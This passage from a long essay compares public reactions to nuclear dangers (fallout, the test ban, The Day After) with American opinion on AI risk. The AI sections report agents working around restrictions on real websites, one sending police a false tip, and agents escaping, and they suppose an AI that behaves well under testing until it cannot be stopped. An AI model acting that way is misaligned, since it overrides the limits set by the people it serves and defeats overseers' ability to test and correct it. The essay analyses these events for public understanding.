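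People may have been numb to the threat of nuclear war rather than indifferent to it, but this is difficult to test because a numb person and an indifferent one give the same answers. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945 and found that the typical American had changed remarkably little. When interviewers asked people to describe a nuclear war, they talked more about ruined buildings and barren land than about human beings, and were about twice as likely to be abstract ("utter destruction") as concrete. Survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about human suffering. Lifton would call the Americans numb, but a simpler explanation for the difference is that only the survivors had seen a nuclear attack.

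By the early 1980s about 70 per cent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40 per cent in the 1950s. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of such a war in their lifetime at one in three. Fiske points out that a patient whose doctor gave her those odds would be very upset, yet most people seldom thought about nuclear war. Most supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, 77 per cent in one survey, but they did not write letters, join organisations or even sign petitions.

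Fiske was less surprised than many of her colleagues by the public's inaction on nuclear war. Most people do nothing about most political issues beyond voting, if that, so their inaction on this one needs no special psychological explanation. Some therapists had found deep anxiety in their patients, but people who seek out a therapist known for peace activism are not typical. Fiske thought the question would remain open until somebody conducted long interviews with a representative sample. Numbing may well be real in some people, but it seems unnecessary as an explanation for the whole public, since ordinary busyness and doubt that they could make a difference explain most of what people told interviewers.

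The few who did act took the danger seriously and did what they thought would work. Anti-nuclear activists had attitudes only slightly stronger than everyone else's, but they thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and believed that citizens could prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, also thought a war was fairly likely, but they believed that nobody could prevent it and that they could live through it. Fiske argues more generally that making an issue salient strengthens whatever response people were already inclined to make, but rarely changes their minds about policy. Studies of the 1983 television film *The Day After* found the same.

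The lack of a workable remedy explains the fate of the 1945 campaign better than terror does. By the end of 1946 the negotiations over international control had effectively failed, and Americans who took the scientists seriously could no longer do much about the danger. In 1950 the government offered the hydrogen bomb as a response. It was a bad remedy by the scientists' standards, but the country could pursue it without Soviet agreement.

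### What Americans say about AI

Polls on AI should be read with the same distinctions as polls on the bomb, because people can be uneasy about AI in general without fearing extinction, and can fear extinction without thinking about it much. Four American surveys show the difference. Two are by the polling organisations Pew Research Center and YouGov, one is by Rethink Priorities, a research group that has studied opinion on AI risk, and one is by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition.

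| What it measures | What the pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General unease | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both (Pew, June 2025) | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Worry about extinction | How concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth (YouGov, June 2025) | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
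| Salience | How much people worry in daily life about the negative effects of AI on themselves or society (Rethink Priorities, 2023) | About 70% a little or not at all |
| Policy | Whether government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly (Gallup, spring 2025) | 80% yes |

Someone can be "somewhat concerned" about a possibility while thinking it very unlikely, so the 43 per cent figure does not mean that two in five Americans expect AI to kill everyone. After two years of warnings by famous scientists, the level of concern was about where it had started. YouGov got 46 per cent in April 2023, the month before the extinction statement, and 37 per cent in March 2025.

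The 2023 surveys by Rethink Priorities are the closest parallel to the Cornell study. About six in ten Americans agreed with the extinction statement when they read it, but most people worried little about AI day to day. As in 1946, people accepted that experts saw a grave danger but went on living as before.

All these surveys came before the break-ins, resignations and employees' letter of 2026, so they serve best as a baseline. Repeating the same questions in the same words is the right way to measure the effect of those events. A new question about whether AI "threatens humanity" would probably get a higher number than YouGov's, which would make it look as if opinion had changed. An open question about the country's most important problem, like the one pollsters asked in October 1945, would also be useful, because a person who says yes to every worry on a list may not think of any of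 them unprompted. Eberhart's remark about a threatening incident suggests that salience should have risen more than anything else. If Fiske is right, it will also have fallen again within weeks unless the incidents continued.

Drawing more public attention to the danger may help people who warn about AI more than it helped the atomic scientists, because public opinion was different at the outset. Most Americans already opposed sharing the bomb in 1945, so anything that made them think about it more was likely to strengthen that view. In 2025, most Americans already wanted AI safety rules even if development slowed somewhat. That support may depend on how the question was worded. Gallup mentioned slower development as the drawback, and people might answer differently if asked about falling behind China.

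Efficacy looks like the weak point again. The International Dialogues on AI Safety and "Pacing the Frontier" call for action by governments and companies, which leaves an ordinary reader with no obvious next step. Americans can't leave this worry to the experts as comfortably as they did in 1946, because some experts now say publicly that they don't know how to control what they are building. But that admission could easily make people feel more helpless.

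The research suggests an inexpensive experiment to test whether people are more likely to act after a frightening description, a specific request, or both. One group would read a description of how people might lose control of an AI system. A second would read the same description followed by one specific request, such as calling a named senator about a named bill before a vote, with some evidence that such calls have changed votes. A third would read only the request. A month later, the researchers would count the calls each group made. Tests of whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms don't answer this question, because they measure people's concerns, not their actions.

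Telling people how to act on a warning about AI would be harder than giving them a map to a Yale health centre, as Leventhal did. A frightened voter who doubts that China would keep an agreement to slow down can instead support an American Manhattan Project for AI, which the government could begin without anyone else's consent. People who use fear to win support for a shared slowdown therefore need to put at least as much effort into showing that one is possible as into describing the danger.

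## Present harm and distant catastrophe: fallout and AI incidents

In 1946 the atomic scientists warned Americans about a war that had not started. From 1954 campaigners could also point to a present harm, the radioactive strontium that nuclear tests were putting into milk. Parents could understand this harm, laboratories could measure it, and it came from the same bombs that governments were preparing to use in war. People who warn about AI would like a present harm of this kind, since it might make the larger danger easier to believe. The fallout campaign is the best available test of whether a present harm has that effect.

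### From a Pacific test to a child's bones

Strontium-90 is a radioactive atom that forms when uranium or plutonium splits. Hydrogen bombs usually get much of their energy from this splitting, called fission, so a large one makes a lot of strontium-90. It reached children in five steps.

1. A bomb exploding near the ground sucks up earth or coral, which mixes with the radioactive remains of the weapon. The heavy particles fall within hours.
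2. The explosion pushes finer particles into the stratosphere, where they spread around the world. Rain and snow gradually bring them down.
3. Grass takes up the strontium because it is chemically similar to calcium.
4. Cows eat the grass and pass the strontium into their milk.
5. A child who drinks the milk builds the strontium into growing bones and teeth.

About half the strontium-90 in the human diet came from milk, according to the Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for parents in St. Louis. Strontium-90 has a half-life of 28 years, and bone replaces its minerals slowly, so a child could carry some of it into middle age.

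### Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, making it the largest American test ever, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). About an hour and a half later, fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which the Nuclear Museum places 80 miles to the east. The fallout also reached 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen. Washington had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year. The public learned what had happened because the boat got home on 14 March with 23 sick men aboard. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver ailment that the radiation may have aggravated.

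Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, tried to calm the public on 31 March. In *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (1954), he said that the testing had never been out of control and that the islanders looked "well and happy". He blamed the fishermen's skin lesions on chemicals in the coral. He placed their boat "well within the danger area" because its skipper had reportedly heard the explosion six minutes after seeing the flash. Sound travels about 77 miles in six minutes, so Strauss had the distance roughly right. But the boat was 14 miles outside the boundary, which the navy had drawn to keep out spies rather than to protect health.

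Strauss also said that the only contaminated fish were those in the boat's hold. In July, a Food and Drug Administration official told the State Department that a West Coast cannery had found three radioactive tuna from Japan. The department decided for the time being not to tell even its embassy in Tokyo.

The press conference also helped the campaigners, because Strauss said in reply to a question that a hydrogen bomb could be "large enough to take out a city". This alarmed people more than the fish had.

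### Pauling, SANE and the milk

The chemist Linus Pauling began collecting scientists' signatures against nuclear weapons testing in 1957. According to the National Library of Medicine, more than 2,000 American scientists had signed within ten days, and President Eisenhower complained of scientists who seemed "out of their own field of competence". In January 1958 Pauling took an international version to the United Nations. Oregon State University, which holds his papers, lists 9,234 signers besides Pauling. *The scientist who tried to save the world*, published by Ynetnews, gives a figure of more than 11,000, which may include later signatures.

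Pauling's petition stated that each added amount of radiation damages health and will lead to more children with serious defects. This assumes that no dose is too small to do harm. Strauss had said that fallout in the United States was far below harmful levels. Much of the public argument came from the difference between one person's risk and the total harm. Suppose fallout gives one person in 100,000 a fatal cancer (an invented figure). Hardly anyone would change their plans over such a risk, but among the three billion people then alive it would mean 30,000 deaths, and no doctor could tell which cancer deaths fallout had caused.

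The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) grew out of a meeting of 27 prominent citizens in New York in June 1957. That November it bought a full page in the *New York Times* to warn that "we are facing a danger unlike any danger that has ever existed". The 48 signers wanted an immediate end to nuclear explosions and United Nations control of outer space, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Request End of Arms Race* (1957). Katz's *National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy* reports that SANE had about 130 chapters and 25,000 members by the following summer.

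Its next well-known advertisement, in the spring of 1958, showed a mushroom cloud and warned that "thousands of babies will be malformed because of tests to date". It told readers to write to the president, their congressmen and newspaper editors, and to organise a local group. Time's *The Atom* mocked the "well-heeled" signers and called Pauling a longtime supporter of communist-line fronts. Lewis Mumford signed twelve years after complaining that the atomic scientists were shouting too loudly to be heard. Postponing a series of tests was much easier to ask for than international ownership of the world's uranium, and Eisenhower could have done it with one order.

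Later campaigners concentrated on children. Benjamin Spock, whose book on baby care was in millions of homes, appeared with a little girl in a SANE advertisement that began "I am worried". Members of Women Strike for Peace, who first marched in November 1961, carried placards demanding "Pure Milk, Not Poison". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Next Time, Listen to Mother*, they organised through parent-teacher associations and Christmas card lists, and *Newsweek* described them as looking like "perfectly ordinary women".

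### Three hundred thousand teeth

Scientists cannot take bone samples from healthy children, so in August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that they collect shed baby teeth and measure the strontium-90 in them. The crown of a tooth keeps the strontium it took in while forming, so each tooth is a dated record of the strontium in what the mother and child ate.

The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, took up the idea that December. Louise Reiss, a physician, ran the collection with women volunteers. They handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and recruited children through local television programmes. Each child who sent in a tooth got a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". In one month of 1960 the volunteers collected 10,000 teeth. The federal government paid for a laboratory at Washington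 University with a first grant of $197,454. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the laboratory shielded its radiation counter with steel from an old battleship.

The first results came out in *Science* in November 1961. *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* drew on 20,439 teeth and showed that teeth and bones forming in the same conditions take up strontium and calcium in the same ratio, so a tooth could stand in for a bone. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, later reduced the relationship for bottle-fed children to one line:

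strontium in the tooth = K × strontium in the milk

Both quantities are per gram of calcium, and K is 0.63 for a front baby tooth and 0.77 for a second molar. In front teeth from St. Louis, the level rose from 2.19 picocuries per gram of calcium for children born in 1956 to 3.46 for those born in 1958, and peaked at 10.6 around the end of 1963. One picocurie is about two atomic decays per minute. Levels in Californian children were roughly half those in St. Louis children.

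The survey measured exposure but did not follow the children to see who became ill, as the UNC School of Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* points out. Rosenthal wrote that the biological effects of such levels were unknown. So parents knew that strontium was in their children's teeth, but not whether it would hurt them. That was apparently enough to worry many of them, and having mailed in the teeth themselves may have added to their worry.

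### What won the treaty

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The US Senate approved it 80 to 19 that September. Boyer writes that fears of fallout played a "crucial role" in the treaty, and Katz calls it SANE's greatest achievement. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) say the tooth survey was important in winning ratification, though Mangano belongs to the research group that now holds the unused teeth.

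Some claims about the survey's influence cannot be right. The Missouri Encyclopedia says the survey probably contributed to Eisenhower's suspension of testing, but Eisenhower proposed that suspension in 1958, before the collection began, and the laboratory did not open until 1961. The most striking figure also came too late for the Senate's 1963 vote on the test ban treaty. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, but children born in 1963 did not begin losing their baby teeth until around 1969. Senators did have figures for milk, because the Public Health Service announced in August 1963 that strontium-90 in milk had doubled in a year. The Harvard Crimson's *Relevant Information* urged the Senate to take this into account.

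Opinion polls pose the most serious challenge to the usual story. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) reviewed 61 polls and found that Americans treated continued US testing and a mutual ban with the Soviet Union as separate issues. Between 1946 and 1963, an average of 60 per cent said the United States should go on testing, and 28 per cent said it should not. An average of 67 per cent said it should agree with the Soviet Union that both would stop. A month after the Lucky Dragon came home, 71 per cent wanted the hydrogen bomb tests to go ahead.

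The share of people who could explain fallout rose from 17 per cent in 1955 to 56 per cent in 1961, the largest gain in public knowledge that Graham found on any nuclear issue. But in 1961, 61 per cent did not think the air yet contained enough radiation to be dangerous. Only 10 to 20 per cent gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a ban. When pollsters asked an open question about the country's most important problem, 1 to 5 per cent mentioned nuclear testing.

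Graham concludes that campaigners damaged their own cause by asking for a halt without making clear that the Soviet Union must stop too. Adlai Stevenson did this as the Democratic candidate for president in 1956. Eisenhower replied that any ban had to be mutual and verifiable, a view most voters shared, and won 41 states.

Diplomacy and fear of war explain the timing of the test ban better than fallout in milk does. Eisenhower moved towards a ban in 1957 and 1958, after the United States had learned to test large weapons underground and a scientific panel had told him that inspectors could detect cheating. By the summer of 1962 American negotiators had proposed a draft close to the final treaty, but the Soviet Union wasn't interested. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, 59 per cent of Americans in one poll named Cuba or the chance of war as the country's main problem. The crisis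 barely changed what Americans thought of a test ban, but it gave President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev a strong reason to reach one. A private count in 1963 showed that a ban on all tests would fall ten votes short in the Senate, and Moscow still refused the inspections that such a ban would have needed. The two leaders settled for banning the tests that were easy to detect from a distance.

Graham probably undervalues the campaign in one respect. Polls that ask people for their reasons usually record the first one that comes to mind, and politicians hear from more than the average voter. Eisenhower said repeatedly that public opinion was pressing him to negotiate. His administration also agreed to scientific studies of fallout, and in 1959 it took responsibility for radiation safety away from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had been judging the safety of its own tests. Concern about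 fallout also gave a partial treaty its value, because a treaty that let both sides keep testing underground was weak arms control but quite a good way of reducing the contamination of milk. The campaign therefore seems to have helped keep testing on the political agenda and make a partial treaty worth signing, while the missile crisis and the prospect of a mutual agreement did more to get it signed and ratified.

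### What the treaty left alone

To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised to increase underground testing and stay ready to resume atmospheric testing. Alvarez and Mangano acknowledge that the treaty did not slow the growth of the arsenals, but they also call it the first global environmental agreement. France and China had not signed and continued to test above ground. Strontium-90 levels in St. Louis milk fell quickly from their peak until 1967, then stayed at a little under half that peak.

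The treaty thus removed most of the measurable harm but did little to reduce the danger of war. Governments can often fix a present harm without addressing the catastrophe it is supposed to illustrate, and doing so is usually easier.

### What could play the part of fallout for AI

Fallout was measurable, people felt it as a threat to their own families, and it came from the same weapons that would be used in the war they feared. Each of the harms from AI in 2026 lacks at least one of these features.

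Cyberattacks are the easiest to count. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The victims feel the harm, but they can't tell from a stolen password whether an AI system took it, and the Japanese figures do not separate the attacks that involved AI. These attacks have a real link to catastrophic misuse, since a system that helps people break into a company may help them break into a power grid, but only a weak link to catastrophic loss of control, because the systems were doing what their users wanted.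 The British agency also said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen, so the obvious remedy is better security rather than slower AI development.

AI agents that act without permission resemble the feared catastrophe much more closely. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. People who fear loss of control expect the same behaviour from far more capable systems, with far worse results. But hardly anyone was hurt in these incidents. In one case a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and the police system marked it as spam. The public also depends on the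 companies to report how many incidents occur, much as it once depended on the Atomic Energy Commission for information about fallout.

Young people's job losses are the most personal of the three. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the subject is work, relationships or mental health, while talk of extinction has not produced lasting mobilisation. Measurements of the job losses disagree. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people fell further in exposed occupations, but it found no clear fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found youth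 hiring down in jobs with little exposure to AI as well, which suggests that something else is at least partly responsible. Even a conclusive result would reveal little about loss of control, because a company that replaces its junior staff with software has a system that works as intended. At most, the job losses would show that AI can do more of what people do, which is one premise of the larger warning.

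The incidents with agents therefore provide the best evidence about loss of control, and job losses are probably the best way to get attention, whereas fallout did both. The agent incidents would be more useful to the public if someone other than the developers counted them and published, for example, a monthly figure for unauthorised actions per million hours of agent use. The milk figures were persuasive partly because the Public Health Service published them regularly and did not build bombs itself.

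### Warning shots

People who work on AI risk often hope for a warning shot, an event that does limited harm but reveals a much larger danger early enough for people to act on it. The Bravo test fits this description fairly well. It killed few people at the time, and it showed that a weapon's designers could underestimate its yield by a factor of two and a half.

The Eisenhower administration wanted to keep even the word "thermonuclear" out of public discussion, and the test might have stayed secret much longer if the Lucky Dragon had been fishing somewhere else. An AI developer can also be the only witness to its own accident. It took about two months for anyone to detect and report the false tip in Philadelphia.

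People can also see a warning shot and draw the opposite conclusion. Despite the international outcry after Bravo, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against a moratorium because the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union might cheat. Similarly, a defence ministry that sees an AI system break into computers on its own can conclude that it needs such a system. Others will treat the event as an ordinary fault to repair, as security specialists proposed after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. They may be right, since a fault that engineers can fully repair is not a sign of anything worse.

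A warning shot may also never come. If small accidents are ten times as common as catastrophic ones, and they happen independently, the chance that the first accident is a catastrophe is only one in eleven. That reasoning works for reactors and aircraft, but it fails for an AI system that can tell when people are testing it and behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, because such a system would produce no small accidents of the relevant kind. Nobody knows whether future AI will be like that, so people who wait for a warning shot risk getting none before a catastrophe.

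### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics think warnings about extinction distract from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* examines that editorial and a *Washington Post* article that called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk".

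Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Except for a control group that saw no headlines, each participant saw five news headlines with their opening lines, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

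If extinction talk distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should rate those harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that large by chance, corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Corrected probability |
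|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
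| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the opposite side of the dispute from Hoes but welcomes her finding. It objects to her phrase "sci-fi doom" but treats it as a sign that any bias she had would have worked against her result.

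The experiments tested a narrower question than the one *Nature* raised. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. Talk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects in both places without changing readers' views. Hoes and Gilardi also measured people's views just after they had read five headlines, and a year of such headlines might have a different effect.

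The nuclear case is a clearer example of present harm distracting from distant catastrophe. SANE had campaigned about both fallout in milk and nuclear war. Spock wrote that he was worried "not so much about the effect of past tests" as about the prospect of endless future ones. Once the treaty had dealt with most of the fallout, the public lost interest in the weapons, even though they remained. Campaigners who use hacked accounts or lost jobs to draw attention to loss of control over AI should expect governments to respond with better account security and retraining, and will need a further demand ready.

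## Films, books and scenarios that depict the catastrophe

Laboratories could measure strontium in milk but not a nuclear war that had not happened, so writers and film-makers tried to make people picture one. Others now do the same for an AI catastrophe. Such a work may change what people know, how much they think about the danger, what policy they want or what they do about it. It may also leave most of its audience unchanged but affect a few people in power. When a film gets a whole country talking, its admirers easily assume that it also changed opinions.

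### Six ways to imagine a nuclear war

John Hersey's "Hiroshima" took up the whole of *The New Yorker* for 31 August 1946. Americans had mostly seen the city in photographs of flattened blocks. Hersey told the stories of six survivors, including a clerk pinned under a bookcase and a Methodist minister who ferried the wounded across a river, and made no argument about policy. The Cornell researchers ran their second survey that month, too early to measure the article's effect.

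Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), which Stanley Kramer filmed in 1959, shows almost no destruction. Everyone in the northern hemisphere is already dead, and people in Melbourne go to work and tend their gardens while they wait for the fallout to drift south. The story relies on grief rather than horror. Its weak point was the science, because the weapons of the 1950s could not have produced enough fallout to kill everybody. Eisenhower's officials prepared answers to questions about the film.

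Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) makes fun of the people in charge and their reasoning. A mad American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union, which has built but not yet announced a machine that will automatically destroy all life in response. To get the joke, viewers must understand that a threat cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it.

Peter Watkins made *The War Game* for the BBC in 1965. It depicts a nuclear attack on Kent in the style of a news report. The BBC showed it privately to government officials, then kept it off television until 1985, saying it was too horrifying to broadcast. Cinemas did show it, and it won an Academy Award as a documentary, although the attack was fictional.

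In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell conceded that scientists could not be sure a nuclear war would end humanity. But he argued that people should treat the possibility as if it were a certainty, because extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and no political aim could justify that gamble. People who now worry about existential risk from AI often reason in much the same way.

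The BBC broadcast *Threads* in September 1984. The film follows two Sheffield families through a nuclear attack, then covers the next 13 years, including a nuclear winter and the growth of a generation of children who can barely speak. It was meant for viewers who assumed survivors would eventually rebuild.

Researchers measured very little of these works' effects on their audiences. They measured much more for *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, because the American network ABC announced it well before broadcasting it on 20 November 1983.

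### The fight over The Day After

After seeing *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant, Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures, had the idea for the television film *The Day After*. Another source was a short story about life in Charlottesville, Virginia, after a nuclear war, which the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, had attached to its 1979 report on the subject. An Arms Control Today article, also titled *The Day After*, describes how the story caught the film-makers' attention.

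The film introduces farmers, a surgeon, students and airmen around Lawrence and Kansas City. American missiles launch from silos in the fields, Soviet missiles strike, and the survivors slowly die of radiation sickness. No character expresses a political opinion. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) traces how the filmmakers presented this approach as a public service for "ordinary Americans". They turned down the Department of Defense's help because it wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war. But ABC cut a reference to the Pershing missiles that the United States was about to place in West Germany.

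The film was less neutral than ABC claimed. The screenwriter, Edward Hume, listed Schell's book and one by Helen Caldicott among his sources, and nothing on the list supported the administration's suggestion that Americans could easily survive a nuclear war. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar".

Campaigners for the Freeze obtained copies of the film months early and organised viewing parties. One of their allies boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives who had not seen the film objected that it showed deterrence failing, and the evangelist Jerry Falwell demanded equal time. Advertisers stayed away until ABC dropped its price below the original $135,000 for 30 seconds. ABC refused to run an anti-nuclear group's advertisement during the film or for 48 hours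 afterwards.

The White House prepared as well. In a memo of 3 November headed *The Day After*, Kevin Hopkins (1983) warned Edwin Meese, the president's counsellor, that the film could have "a significant effect on public opinion". Hopkins thought the administration could limit the damage and perhaps even use the film. A plan followed within a week. Officials wrote talking points for friendly columnists and a list of questions and answers for military base commanders (Powell, 2023, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*).

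Psychiatrists and teachers warned parents not to let young children watch the film. Counsellors staffed telephone lines for distressed viewers, but the lines stayed mostly quiet. Some children were upset, while others, according to Overpeck, asked when it was supposed to get scary.

As soon as *The Day After* ended, ABC put Secretary of State George Shultz on the air. The presenter Ted Koppel asked him whether American citizens could do anything, and Shultz suggested supporting the president's policies. Koppel asked if there was anything else, and Shultz avoided the question. The film's closing caption expressed the hope that the world's nations and leaders would find a way to avert such a day, but it didn't suggest anything viewers could do.

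Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million, while Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, say more than 80 million. The film had a rating of 46 and a share of 62, meaning that it was on in 46 per cent of homes with a television and 62 per cent of homes watching television at that hour. The country had about 84 million homes with a television, so some 39 million tuned in. An audience of 80 million would mean two viewers per home and 100 million about two and a half, so either figure is possible.

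### What the surveys found

The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman questioned the same people before and after the broadcast. Afterwards, people expected less from shelters, medical care and food supplies, and rated their own chances of survival lower. Worry and time spent thinking about nuclear war increased most among less-educated viewers. People also thought more about nuclear war if they had read newspaper articles about the film or discussed it with someone. Respondents' views on nuclear policy did not change.

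Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more, whether or not they had watched. They also had less desire to survive such a war and less confidence that their own political actions could help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say that they intended to do something, especially if they had seen the film.

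It seems odd that people would feel less able to help and more inclined to try. One explanation is that people can tell an interviewer they intend to act without having to follow through. Fiske reviewed the research on the film three years before Schofield and Pavelchak's paper appeared. She reports that viewers did telephone anti-nuclear groups, but mainly for information, and that politicians did not get a flood of letters. She also concluded that the film had essentially no effect on viewers' sense of efficacy or how likely they thought a war was, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak found changes in both. The fall in efficacy, at least, is what Kim Witte's later model of fear appeals would predict for a film that presents an enormous threat without a remedy.

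Crossen and Smith's team, which included William Adams of George Washington University, telephoned random national samples before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. Views of nuclear war and defence spending did not change. The one surprise was a rise in support for Reagan, which the team called a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, meaning that people tend to back their leader in a crisis. *Time* magazine reported a similar poll, in which more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching and fewer expected a war.

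Campaigners had not foreseen this, but it should not have greatly surprised them. Some of the people Cornell interviewed in 1946 had found the bomb's power reassuring. A viewer who had just watched Kansas burn could also reasonably want a strong president, and Shultz appeared on screen within minutes and argued for one. The telephone polls cannot separate the film's effect from that of Shultz's appearance.

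The emotional effect was strong but seems to have been brief. In *War of the Worlds Revisited*, Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) gave questionnaires to 37 people who watched the film at a Unitarian church, at a medical school or at home. Their average score on a standard anxiety scale, which runs from 20 to 80, rose from 40.9 just before the film to 54.7 just after. Only 19 people returned the questionnaire three days later. They averaged 42.2, slightly below their own average before the film. The participants were volunteers, and at least a third were active in anti-nuclear groups, so the numbers are a rough guide at best. The film raised men's scores by 11 points, while a film about woodworking accidents had raised them by 14 in an earlier experiment with undergraduates.

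The evidence is firmest on policy opinions. Fiske cites more than a dozen studies, with national, local and classroom samples and intervals from minutes to months, and none of them found a change in what people wanted done about nuclear weapons. Most Americans already favoured a mutual freeze, which left little room for an increase. But *Amerika*, a conservative series about life under Soviet occupation and the danger of weakness, which ABC broadcast in 1987, did not increase support for higher military spending either. Adams asked people before and after the broadcast whether military spending was too high, too low or about right. According to the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987), 45 per cent said too high beforehand, 15 per cent too low and 39 per cent about right. Among those who watched, the figures were 42, 15 and 42 per cent.

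### When publicity comes first

All these studies compare people before the broadcast with people after it, but by November there was no longer a true baseline. Activists had been passing around copies of the film since late summer, and *Newsweek* had put it on its cover. On 30 October, the astronomer Carl Sagan had introduced millions of newspaper readers to nuclear winter.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10 per cent of Americans thought about nuclear war every week in August, 30 per cent in early November and 40 per cent after the broadcast. A survey that began two weeks before the broadcast would find a rise of 10 points, although the film and the argument about it had together produced a rise of 30. A poll on the night itself would miss even more, because it would measure only the effect of the two hours of television.

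Comparing viewers with non-viewers does not isolate the film's effect, because non-viewers had read the same magazines and heard the same arguments at work. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in both groups. The publicity may have mattered more than the film, which is Fiske's interpretation, or viewers may have told non-viewers what they had seen. Viewers had also chosen to watch, so they may have differed from non-viewers to begin with.

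Surveys in the following weeks also reflected reactions to other news. Three days after the ABC broadcast, the first Pershing missiles reached West Germany and Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on such weapons. These events gave people a reason to worry more about war in December, regardless of the broadcast.

These difficulties mostly affect the findings about salience and mood. They affect the policy finding less, because the studies would have missed a change in policy views only if publicity had caused it before the first surveys. National polls don't suggest that it did, since about eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze in 1982. Powell also combined answers to 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991 and found that the average share who thought nuclear war likely or inevitable was 40 per cent in 1982 and 39 per cent in 1983. The questions differed in wording, so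 the one-point fall isn't meaningful, but a large surge of fear should have shown up in the averages.

### Whether it changed Reagan's mind

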